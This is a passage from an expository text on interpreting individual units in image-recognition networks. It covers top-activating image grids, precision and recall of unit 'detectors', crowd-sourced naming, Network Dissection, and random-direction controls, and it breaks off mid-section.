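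Girshick and colleagues examined pool5, a layer with 256 channels of 6 by 6 positions each, and used "unit" to mean one position in one channel. Region proposals reduce the bias from scoring by a fixed position because they frame the same object in many ways, and some will put it where the unit responds. A unit near the centre of the map also has a receptive field that covers most of the region.

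Girshick and colleagues chose not to average the top regions into one picture, because they wanted to see the different kinds of input that activate a unit. If eight regions showed dog faces and eight showed rows of dots, the average would be a blur resembling neither. Averaging would also hide the variation in pose, size and lighting that Zeiler and Fergus had wanted to show.

### Reading the six rows

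The main figure shows six units, which the researchers selected as a representative sample. The labels below are theirs.

| Row | Label | 1st value | 3rd value | 16th value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Dog faces and dot arrays | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Red blobs | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Text | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 5 | Triangular structures with windows | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
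| 6 | Specular reflections (highlights on shiny surfaces) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The R-CNN paper's labels are not quite consistent. The figure's caption labels the first row "people", while the main text describes a detector for human faces. Only a people detector should respond to a person photographed from behind. The unit in the second row responds to both dog faces and arrays of dots. It is an early example of what researchers now call a polysemantic unit, unless it responds to a dog's eyes and nose because they resemble a small array of dots.

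Several interpretations fit the pictures in the third and sixth rows. Each predicts a different activation if someone edits the pictures and measures again.

| Row | Possible reading | An edit that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Red blobs | Any red surface | Fill the whole region with red |
| Red blobs | A compact patch of any strong colour | Turn the red patch blue |
| Red blobs | Certain red objects, such as flags | Replace the object with a plain red disc |
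| Specular reflections | Shiny materials | Paint out the highlights but keep the metal or glass |
| Specular reflections | Small bright spots on a darker background | Add white dots to a matt surface |
| Specular reflections | Sources of light | Replace the shiny object with a lit lamp |

Other viewers may well have read the units differently. CS231n's *Understanding and visualizing ConvNets*, a set of notes on a 2016 Stanford lecture, lists dogs, flags, text and lights among the things pool5 units respond to. The notes do not identify the rows, but "flags" and "lights" could easily be someone else's names for the red blobs and the reflections. Girshick and colleagues did not report any edits of this kind, so their figure does not show which reading is right.

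Girshick and colleagues printed each region's activation, which most grids omit, after dividing it by the highest value that any position in the same channel reached. A value of 0.7 therefore means 70 per cent of the channel's maximum. In the red-blob row, the top region is an outlier. The values drop from 1.0 to 0.7 by the third region and then stay at about 0.7 until the fourteenth. Nothing suggests a sharp drop after the sixteenth, where the figure stops. Those sixteen regions are 0.00016 per cent of the 10 million, and many thousands more could have values above 0.5 without any of them showing a red blob.

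An appendix adds 20 more units with 24 regions each. These are the first 20 channels at one central position, so there is less reason to suspect they were picked for clarity. In most of these rows, the activation also falls to 0.6 or 0.7 by the last region, and in one it falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

Girshick and colleagues concluded that the network seems to combine a small number of units tuned to object classes with a distributed representation of shape, texture, colour and material. In a distributed representation, many units together carry information that none of them carries alone. The 26 rows are compatible with this conclusion but can't establish it, because they omit the regions that activated each unit less strongly.

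### The other cats

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) wrote in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* that if the ten images that most activate a filter all show cats, it remains unclear how the filter responds to other images of cats. Girshick and Malik had themselves worked on R-CNN.

One question is whether a network contains units like "grandmother cells". Some neuroscientists have conjectured that the brain has such cells, each responding only to one very specific and complex thing, such as the face of one's grandmother, and that they help people recognise objects. The idea is hard to test in a brain. Researchers once found a neuron in a patient that responded selectively to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, but they had shown the patient only about 100 images. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*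 (2018) cites an estimate that between 50 and 150 other images would also have activated it. In an artificial network, an experimenter can test a unit on every image in the dataset.

Agrawal and colleagues defined a grandmother-cell filter for cats as one that fires strongly on all cats and on nothing else. This can be measured with two quantities from information retrieval. Choose a threshold and treat every image above it as one that the unit has marked as a cat. Then

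$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{cats above the threshold}}{\text{all images above the threshold}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{cats above the threshold}}{\text{all cats in the dataset}}.$$

"Nothing else" requires high precision, and "all cats" requires high recall. Lowering the threshold can only raise recall or leave it unchanged, but it usually reduces precision. Average precision (AP) combines the two over all thresholds. In its simplest form, it takes the precision at the rank of each cat in the sorted list and averages these values:

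$$\text{AP}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{k\,:\,\text{image }k\text{ is a cat}}\text{precision}(k),$$

where $P$ is the number of cats and $\text{precision}(k)$ is the precision among the top $k$ images. A perfect cat detector ranks every cat above every other image and has an AP of 1.

Here is an invented example. A probe dataset has 10,000 images, of which 500 show cats, and a unit ranks them as follows.

| Images above the threshold | Cats among them | Precision | Recall |
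|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.018 |
| 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 400 | 60 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 2,000 | 150 | 0.075 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

This unit would be nearly useless as a cat detector, although its nine-image grid would show only cats and almost anyone would call it one. A threshold low enough to include 60 of the 500 cats also lets in 340 other images. If the cats are evenly spread between the ranks in the table, the AP is about 0.12, compared with about 0.05 for a random order, so the unit does have some connection with cats.

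### Agrawal and colleagues' tests of 256 filters

Agrawal and colleagues measured all 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of a network like R-CNN's. They call this layer conv-5, but they take its values after pooling, so it is the same as pool5. For each filter, they kept only the highest value in the 6-by-6 map. They used the contents of the boxes around objects in PASCAL VOC 2007 as input, to reduce the influence of the background. They calculated each filter's AP for each of the 20 classes and plotted precision against recall for the five best filters per class.

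They found filters resembling grandmother cells for only a few classes: bicycle, person, car and cat. For most of the others, precision dropped considerably even at modest recall. Precision also depends on how common a class is, so their plots include a random filter for comparison. The test was fairly lenient in one respect, because a bicycle filter only had to separate bicycles from 19 other kinds of object in ready-made boxes, not from everything a photograph can contain.

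A second experiment measured how many filters the network needs to recognise a class. For each class, Agrawal and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which adds up the 256 filter values with a weight for each. They ranked the filters by the size of their weights, trained new classifiers on only the top 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and so on, and compared the results with the performance of all 256. These are some of the figures for the fine-tuned network:

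| Class | Filters for 50% of full performance | Filters for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 10 |
| Bicycle | 1 | 30 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 2 | 25 |
| Dog | 3 | 35 |
| Bus | 5 | 35 |
| Cow | 10 | 50 |
| Sofa | 15 | 80 |
| Bird | 20 | 80 |

Agrawal and colleagues summarise the last column as around 30 to 40 filters for most classes. This holds for 11 of the 20 classes in the fine-tuned network, while four need fewer and five need between 50 and 80. For bicycle, one filter gets halfway and the remaining gain takes dozens, so a fairly good single filter can coexist with a distributed code. The numbers may be somewhat too high, because the classifier can divide the weight between two filters that carry the same information, which lowers both in the ranking.

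Agrawal and colleagues also compared the 50 most useful filters for each pair of classes. If the choices were random, two classes would share 19.5 per cent of them on average (50 out of 256). The actual overlap was small, although related classes were more likely to share filters. The researchers took this as further evidence of a distributed code, but it would also fit a more orderly arrangement in which each class has its own group of filters.

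Single units perform better near the output. After fine-tuning, one unit in fc-7, the second fully connected layer, was enough to reach half of the full performance for 18 of the 20 classes. Reaching 90 per cent took 2 to 40 units, depending on the class.

Another experiment by Agrawal and colleagues suggests that a filter's highest activations are less special than a grid of its top images makes them look. They replaced every positive activation with 1 and everything else with 0, so that a barely active filter counted the same as one at its maximum, and then trained classifiers on the result. On PASCAL image classification, the AP averaged over all classes fell from 65.6 to 60.8 per cent for conv-5, and only from 74.1 to 73.7 per cent for fc-7. Most of the information these classifiers used was therefore in which filters were active at all. On average, about 28 per cent of conv-5 values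 are above zero, and many of these are too low to appear in a top-16 grid. However, the network's own later layers may make more use of the exact values than these newly trained classifiers did.

### Parts instead of whole objects

A filter that detects wheels would do badly in these tests because cars, buses and bicycles all have wheels, but it would still detect something people have a name for. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, therefore repeated the tests for parts such as heads, legs and wheels, using a version of the PASCAL photographs with boxes around 105 kinds of part.

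They treated every local peak in a filter's activation map as a detection, and counted it as correct if its box had an IoU of at least 0.4 with a labelled part. Since a receptive field is always square and usually much larger than an ear or a tail, they trained a small model for each filter and part to shift and resize the box. They also searched for the best combinations of filters, because one filter might not cover all the ways a part can look.

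With this help, 34 of the 105 parts had a filter or combination of filters that detected them well enough to count as a detector. Most were large or distinctive parts such as torsos, heads and wheels. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues call the number modest and write that earlier papers gave too strong an impression by showing responses to only a few images.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also asked people to look at the ten images of each object class that most activated a filter, with the active regions highlighted. On average per class, the annotators matched 7 per cent of filters to a semantic part and about 10 per cent to something else, such as a colour or a group of parts. They found no consistent content for most filters. But among the filters that contributed most to recognising a class, about nine per class, 40 per cent matched a part. The team suggests that this overlap could explain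 why earlier researchers thought part detectors were common.

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) learned a set of weights over all filters for each concept. They found that most concepts need several filters, and that one filter often helps to encode several concepts. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) reports that Fong and Vedaldi recommend 16 filters for an object. Agrawal and colleagues gave 30 to 40, but the two numbers come from different tasks and standards of success.

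### A butterfly unit and a bus unit

The R-CNN researchers could test units against only 20 broad classes. ImageNet has 1,000, many of them narrow, so a unit that looks unselective for "bird" could still be an excellent detector of one species. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) looked for such units in AlexNet. They ran about 1.3 million photographs through the network, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded the activations of 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers.

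Gale and colleagues started from a definition by Zhou and colleagues, who had crowd workers label the 60 images that most activated a unit. A unit counted as a detector if more than 75 per cent of those images showed the same thing. Zhou and colleagues reported 15 dog detectors in one layer of an ImageNet network. Gale and colleagues approximated this test by using ImageNet's own labels.

One unit in fc6, the first fully connected layer, easily passed. Of its top 60 images, 59 showed monarch butterflies, a precision of 0.98. But the dataset contained 1,241 monarchs, so the recall at that threshold was only 0.05. The average monarch produced an activation of 39, compared with a maximum of 95, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit. This unit resembles the invented cat unit, except that its top 60 images nearly all match the label, instead of only the top nine. Displaying more images would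 have made the label look more secure, but the recall would still have been very low.

Gale and colleagues then chose the threshold with the highest "informedness", which is recall plus the share of non-butterflies that fall below the threshold, minus one. The unit scored 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But they found that more than 99 per cent of the images above that threshold were not monarchs.

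This figure sounds worse than it is, because only about one image in 580 in the dataset shows a monarch. If a detector found every monarch and wrongly accepted just 1 per cent of the other images, about 85 per cent of the images it marked would still contain no monarch. The unit's activation was zero for about 83 per cent of all images but for only 6 per cent of monarch images, so it carries a good deal of information about monarchs but does not identify them by itself.

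None of the 5,210 units met the strict definition of a grandmother cell, which requires every image of one class to activate the unit more strongly than any other image does. The closest was another monarch unit, in fc7, but only 8 per cent of monarch images activated it more strongly than every image from the other classes.

Gale and colleagues also examined two newer networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, in which Network Dissection had identified bus detectors. This method compares a unit's activation maps with photographs in which people have labelled every pixel. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a unit counts as a detector if the intersection over union (IoU) of its active area and the concept's pixels is above 0.04. Gale and colleagues tested the bus detectors on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them labelled as buses. For every unit, at least 40 of the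 100 most activating images were not labelled as buses.

In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest Network Dissection score for buses responded about three times as strongly to buses as to other images on average (72.5 against 22.8), and 99 per cent of buses activated it to some degree. Yet none of its top 100 images had a bus label. Some may contain an unlabelled bus, since each ImageNet photograph has only one label, but this seems unlikely to account for all 100. Something else activates the unit even more strongly, so someone looking at its grid would probably never think of buses. The grid therefore hides a real preference, unlike the butterfly unit's grid, which makes that unit look more selective than it is.

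Averages can mislead in other ways. Gale and colleagues examined an index that compares the mean activation for one class, $\mu_A$, with the mean for all other images, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

$$\frac{\mu_A-\mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A+\mu_{\neg A}}.$$

A unit that responds to a single cat photograph and nothing else gets the maximum score of 1 on this index, even though it misses every other cat. One fc6 unit in AlexNet scored 0.93 for a class that accounted for only one of the 100 images that activated it most.

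Gale and colleagues acknowledge that how selective a unit must be to count as an "object detector" is partly a question of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, the unit responds to most images of a class and most of the images it responds to belong to that class, so recall and precision both exceed one half. They conclude that none of the hidden units they examined should be called an object detector. They describe the butterfly unit as responding to some unknown features that occur more often in monarchs than in other classes.

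## Asking people to name what the images share: units in scene-recognition networks

The 75 per cent rule that Gale and colleagues tested comes from *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014). Zhou and colleagues paid online workers to name what the images in each unit's grid had in common, and scored each name by how many of the images fitted it. Three years later, an overlapping team used photographs with labelled pixels instead of workers. This let them score a name against a whole dataset, but only if the name was on their list.

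### A network that learned scenes

Zhou and colleagues compared two networks with AlexNet's design. One had learned to sort 1.3 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. The other had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs from Places, a collection of scenes, into 205 categories such as bedroom and art gallery.

They chose scenes because the parts of a scene have names, such as the bed, lamp and walls of a bedroom. A network may recognise a dog by fragments that no word describes, and then nobody can say whether a unit has found a "real" part. The Places dataset doesn't label the objects in its scenes, so if a unit responds to lamps, nobody taught the network to look for them.

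An early experiment suggested that the scene network relies on objects. Zhou and colleagues took photographs in which every object was outlined and deleted the objects one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss least reduced the network's score for the correct scene, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed was still present in 87 per cent of the bedrooms, but the wall in only 28 per cent.

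Their probe dataset had about 200,000 images, roughly half of them pictures of single objects from ImageNet's test set and half scenes from the SUN collection. The mixture matters because the two networks respond most strongly to different halves. Of the 100 images with the highest total activation in the second pooling layer, 55 came from ImageNet for the object network and 47 for the scene network. In fc7, near the output, the numbers were 78 and 24. Grids made only from pictures of objects would have left out many of the images that activate the scene network most.

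### Measuring the part of the image a unit uses

Before showing anything to the workers, Zhou and colleagues wanted to cut each photograph down to the part that had activated the unit. The theoretical receptive field is too large for this, so they measured the area that each unit actually uses:

1. Take the images that most activate the unit.
2. Make about 5,000 copies of each image, and cover a different spot in each copy with a patch of random pixels. The patch is 11 by 11 pixels and moves 3 pixels at a time.
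3. Run the copies through the network and record how much the unit's activation changes. The changes, arranged by the position of the patch, form a discrepancy map.
4. Shift each map so that the place where the unit was most active lies in the centre.
5. Average the maps. The area with large changes is the measured receptive field.

The table gives the average side of this area in pixels.

| Layer | In theory | Scene network | Object network |
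|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

In pool5, a square 72 pixels wide has only about 14 per cent of the area of the theoretical receptive field, so a full-sized crop consists mostly of pixels that hardly affect the unit. The two networks have nearly the same average receptive field sizes, although they learned different tasks. Individual pool5 units have a spread of about 20 pixels around the layer's average.

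The method can underestimate the area when the image contains the same information twice. If one eye is enough for a unit to respond to a face, covering either eye alone may barely change the response. But the method tests sensitivity directly, and it doesn't require the backward pass used in Zeiler and Fergus's projections, which may reflect the photograph more than the unit.

### Sixty images and a name

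Zhou and colleagues then showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, the 60 images that most activated a unit, segmented to show the active region. Each worker had to do three things:

- name the theme the images share, in any words;
- mark the images that do not fit it;
- assign the theme to one of six levels: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes.

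To catch careless work, the team included three images with strongly negative scores for the unit. Workers could submit their answers only after marking these as misfits. The unit's precision is the percentage of images that fit the name.

About 60 per cent of the units in each layer had a precision above 75 per cent. These six are from pool5 of the scene network:

| Name | Level | Precision |
|---|---|---|
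| Legs | Object part | 96% |
| Ocean | Scene | 93% |
| Lamps | Object | 84% |
| Pool table | Object | 70% |
| Dinner table | Scene | 60% |
| Shrubs | Object | 54% |

Only two or three of the 60 images for the legs unit were misfits, so the name describes its top-ranked images well. The shrubs unit had misfits in nearly half of its images. A high share of misfits can mean that the unit responds to several things or that the worker chose too narrow a word. "Plants" might have covered more of the shrubs unit's images.

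Among the units above 75 per cent, simple elements and colours were common in the early layers, and objects and scenes were common in the later ones. In pool5 of the scene network, 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects, so 141 did. Slides on the work of Zhou and colleagues instead give 151 for the scene network, and 59 for the object network. People often gave several units the same name. Fifteen units responded to buildings, nine to people at different scales or doing different things, and six to lamps, each to a particular type.

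In the scene network, the number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how often that object was the most useful one for recognising a scene category (0.84) than with how often it appears in SUN (0.54).

People agree much less when the task is stricter. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers 100 synthetic images for each conv5 unit of AlexNet and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. Colours and textures did not count. At least 80 per cent of viewers answered yes for only 4.3 per cent of the units. This is consistent with the earlier result, because Zhou's workers could answer "blue" or "vertical lines", and photographs are probably easier to recognise than synthetic images.

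### What the precision leaves out

The precision is calculated from 60 of the 200,000 images, or 0.03 per cent, so it doesn't depend on how the unit responds to the other lamps in the dataset. A worker can also raise it by choosing a broader word.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the second problem with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a unit responds to pets, so only the dogs and the cat activate it. The table compares the workers' measure with IoU, which here is the number of pictures that both activate the unit and fit the name, divided by the number that do either.

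| Name | Share of active pictures that fit | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 |

The workers' measure gives "pet" and "animal" the same perfect score because it leaves out the three animals that don't activate the unit. Only IoU identifies the right name. Oikarinen and colleagues call the workers' measure recall because they treat the name as a prediction of when the unit will be active, and the measure is the share of activating pictures that fit the name. Zhou and colleagues treat the unit as a detector of the thing named, so in their framing the same number is the unit's precision.

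Oikarinen and colleagues also tested measures on real units. They took the correct concept for a unit and added its label to randomly chosen images until twice as many images carried it. A sound measure should then give a lower score. The IoU score fell for 99.8 per cent of units, but the score on the workers' measure fell for none, because extra labels can only add matches.

Zhou and colleagues tested some units beyond their top 60 images. They matched the workers' names to the object labels in 8,220 SUN photographs and measured how well each unit detected its object. The average precision was 81 per cent for a bed unit, 48 for a mountain unit, 36 for a sofa unit and 13 for a wardrobe unit. The name "bed" therefore describes its unit well even outside the top 60. The wardrobe unit is a poor wardrobe detector, though it may be far better than chance because wardrobes are rare.

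In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that having three workers check every image would cost about $600 to test one name for one unit. They also found that workers were wrong about 13 per cent of the time, even for clear concepts such as lizards. If 10 images out of 1,000 show lizards and mistakes are equally likely on every image, one worker would label about nine of the lizard images correctly, but would also label about 129 other images as lizards.

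### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, avoided this work by using images that people had already labelled. They merged five collections into one called Broden ("broadly and densely labeled dataset"), which has 63,305 images and covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

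Their method treats each unit as an attempt to outline a concept:

1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of the activations exceed, over all images and positions.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels that reach the threshold.
4. Compare the marked area with the labelled area of every concept.
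5. Give the unit the name of the concept with the highest score, and call it a detector if the score is above 0.04.

The score is IoU, computed once for the whole dataset. If $M_k(x)$ is the area that unit $k$ marks in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ the area with the label $c$, then

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|},$$

where the sums cover the images that have labels of the same category as $c$, such as textures.

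In an invented dataset of one million pixels, a unit marks 5,000 and lamps cover 8,000. If 1,500 pixels are in both areas, the score is 1,500 / (5,000 + 8,000 − 1,500), or 0.13. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, a set of slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, reports the same score for a real car unit. Every lamp the unit misses enlarges the denominator, so this score, unlike the workers' precision, is lower when a unit responds to only a few of the lamps.

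In this example, the two areas need to share only 500 pixels to reach 0.04, a tenth of what the unit marks. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained, and notes that even the best examples in the paper reach only about 0.3. The cut-off is still well above chance, since 5,000 pixels chosen at random would include about 40 lamp pixels and score 0.003.

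Marking a fixed 0.5 per cent of pixels also limits the scores. If a concept covers 10 per cent of all pixels, a unit that marks nothing else can score at most 0.05, and if it covers more than 12.5 per cent, no unit can pass the cut-off. A low score may therefore reflect the size of the concept. Bau and colleagues defend the cut-off by arguing that other values change the number of detectors but not the order of the networks. This supports comparing networks, but it doesn't show that a unit with a score of 0.05 for lamps detects them.

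Oikarinen and Weng object that the method uses all images but is meant to explain only the top 0.5 per cent of activations. A unit's weaker responses to other things do not affect the score.

### How many units matched an object

*Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* reports these counts for the last convolutional layer. The last column counts each kind of object once, even if several units match it.

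| Network | Learned from | Units that match an object | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet-152 | Places | 774 | 84 |

AlexNet has more object units when trained on scenes than on ImageNet, as in the 2014 study. ResNet-152, a much deeper network, has fewer matching units when trained on Places, but they match more kinds of object. Dogs are the most common match in the ImageNet networks. The AlexNet trained on Places has 81 matching units, far fewer than the 141 that workers had named as object units in a similar network. The two counts measure different things, because the later method requires overlap across the whole dataset and can only use names in Broden.

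The scores also vary with training. For example, a network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour units, because its input contains no colour. Bau and colleagues also used the counts to compare single units with random combinations of units, which the next section covers.

To check the names, Bau and colleagues went back to Mechanical Turk. Workers saw 15 top images with the active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. Each phrase came from Network Dissection or from people who had named the same units in the earlier study. The table covers only units for which other workers had accepted the name a person gave.

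| Layer | Accepted units | Approval of human names | Approval of Network Dissection's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

People preferred the human names to the method's names in every layer. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports 75 per cent approval for the method's object names in conv5, but only 39 per cent for its texture names. But this check favours names that suit the top images, and the human namers had seen only those images. People named one conv4 unit "windows", while the method named it "chequered". If the unit also responds to chessboards and tablecloths, "chequered" is the better name, but it would look wrong next to a grid of images full of windows.

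### Testing an aeroplane unit and removing others

A later version of the method, described in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), tested some names in other ways. It used a segmentation model, a program that outlines objects in new photographs, to label 1,825 concepts, and raised the share of marked activations to 1 per cent. In a VGG-16 trained on scenes, the last convolutional layer had units for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

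One unit matched aeroplanes with an IoU of only 0.09. The researchers tried it on ImageNet, whose images the network had never seen, and used a single threshold to separate the two aeroplane classes from the rest. The balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on aeroplanes and on other images, was 85.6 per cent. So a unit with a low overlap score can still carry a lot of information about its concept. Like the butterfly unit, though, it would make a poor detector on its own, because aeroplanes are so rare in ImageNet that most pictures above the threshold would show something else.

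They also removed units by setting their output to zero. The four units whose removal most damaged the recognition of ski resorts were named snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing all four lowered the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The names fit what the network needs for the task, which neither a grid of images nor an overlap score can show.

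### The price of a fixed list

A fixed list lets anyone repeat the measurement and compare thousands of units in different networks by the same standard. The score also takes into account photographs of lamps that never reach the top of the ranking. But Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will get a poor match or none if it responds to something people understand but Broden lacks. A worker could have typed the missing word.

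The name also depends on which labelled photographs the researcher uses. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, applied Network Dissection to 123 units twice, with two different parts of Broden: ADE20k, which consists largely of scenes, and Pascal. Sixty units received very different names. Here are four of the ten examples they list:

| Unit | Name with ADE20k | Name with Pascal | Score with ADE20k | Score with Pascal |
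|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant | Potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 239 | Pool table | Horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 257 | Tent | Bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |
| 446 | Pool table | TV | 0.193 | 0.086 |

The difference within the first pair is harmless, but a pool table and a horse are clearly different concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the name from one set usually scored below 0.04 on the other, which counts against the explanation that the unit responds to both. They suspect that the names differ because the two sets contain different mixes of images. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k images. They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training images, which for a scene network would favour ADE20k.

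La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, remove the need for labelled pixels by using a segmentation model that accepts any words the researcher types in. The researcher can add a missing concept in seconds, but still has to think of it. A unit's name can combine up to three concepts, such as "cat or dog". For the highest activations of 512 units in a scene network, the average IoU was 0.079 with the segmentation model's outlines and 0.070 with human ones.

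## Do random combinations of units look just as meaningful?

The researchers in the previous sections inspected one unit at a time, but they could just as easily have ranked photographs by a mixture of units, such as 0.6 times one unit's activation plus 0.8 times another's. If grids for arbitrary mixtures look as coherent as those for single units, a coherent grid is no evidence that a unit has a special role in the network.

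### The random-direction control

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made such grids in the same year as Zeiler and Fergus's nine patches, with Fergus as a co-author. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the list of activations that a layer with $n$ units produces for image $x$. It is a point in a space with $n$ dimensions, one for each unit. They selected images in two ways:

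$$x'=\arg\max_{x\in I}\ \varphi(x)\cdot e_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad x'=\arg\max_{x\in I}\ \varphi(x)\cdot v$$

Here $I$ is a set of images that the network did not train on, and "arg max" means the image with the highest value. The dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The list $e_i$ has a 1 in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere, so the first formula ranks images by unit $i$ alone. The entries of $v$ are random numbers, so the second formula ranks images by a random mixture of all the units, which is a random direction in the space. Each grid shows several images at or near the maximum.

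They did this first for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then for AlexNet with ImageNet's validation set. These are their labels for the grids:

| Images | Single units | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Lower round stroke | Upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke |
| Digits | Upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke | Lower left loop |
| Digits | Left, upper round stroke | Round top stroke |
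| Digits | Diagonal straight stroke | Right, upper round stroke |
| ImageNet | White flowers | White, spread flowers |
| ImageNet | Postures | White dogs |
| ImageNet | Round, spiky flowers | Spread shapes |
| ImageNet | Round green or yellow objects | Dogs with brown heads |

The labels for the random directions are no vaguer than those for the units. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the units' own axes, which they call the natural basis, are no better than random ones for inspecting a layer. In their view, most of the meaningful information lies in the space of activations as a whole.

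Eight grids of each kind are weak evidence for a claim about "any random direction". Szegedy and colleagues wrote the labels themselves and did not report how many directions gave grids they could not label. "Postures" and "spread shapes" are also vague enough to fit many sets of photographs. But their objection to single-unit grids holds even if only a fair share of random directions look meaningful, because a viewer then cannot use coherence to tell a unit from an arbitrary mixture.

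### How an arbitrary mixture can give a coherent grid

A trained network tends to produce similar activations for similar images, particularly in its later layers. Suppose two images have activations $a$ and $b$, and $v$ has length 1. Their scores along $v$ can then differ by no more than the distance between the two points:

$$|a\cdot v-b\cdot v|\le\lVert a-b\rVert.$$

If one photograph of a white dog has a very high score, the photographs close to it in activation space have high scores too. So the highest-scoring images will often come from whichever group of similar images lies furthest in the direction of $v$.

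As an illustration, here is an invented layer with two units and twelve photographs. The direction is $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$.

| Photographs | Activations of units 1 and 2 | Scores along $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Oranges | (9, 1), (10, 1), (9, 2) | 6.2, 6.8, 7.0 |
| White flowers | (1, 9), (2, 9), (1, 10) | 7.8, 8.4, 8.6 |
| White dogs | (7, 7), (8, 7), (7, 8) | 9.8, 10.4, 10.6 |
| Streets | (2, 2), (3, 1), (1, 3) | 2.8, 2.6, 3.0 |

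The top three images are all oranges for unit 1, all white flowers for unit 2 and all white dogs for $v$. Each set is coherent because its images all show one kind of thing, though neither unit ranks white dogs at the top. Every direction between about 27 and 63 degrees from unit 1's axis gives the same three dogs, so $v$ does not need to be chosen carefully.

The contents of the probe dataset also matter here. More than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, which may be why two of the four random directions in AlexNet produced grids of dog images.

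A coherent grid therefore shows that the layer places similar images close together, but not that the unit is a natural part of the network rather than one direction among infinitely many. Showing that requires a test where units do better than random directions.

### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues ran a test of this kind with Network Dissection, comparing two hypotheses. The first is that most directions in the space match some concept that people understand, so the units do too. The second is that such matches are unusual, and training produces them by aligning concepts with single units. If the first is right, replacing the units with random mixtures of them should change which concepts appear but not how many.

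They proceeded as follows:

1. Take the 256 units in conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places. At each position of the activation maps, they give a list of 256 numbers, $f(x)$.
2. Draw a random rotation $Q$, a 256-by-256 matrix that turns the axes but leaves all distances and angles between points unchanged.
3. Replace $f(x)$ with $Qf(x)$. Each of the 256 new "units" is now a mixture of all the old ones.
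4. Score the new units against the labelled images, and count the different concepts that at least one of them matches.

In the invented layer above, one such rotation would make $v$ the first axis and $(-0.8,\,0.6)$ the second.

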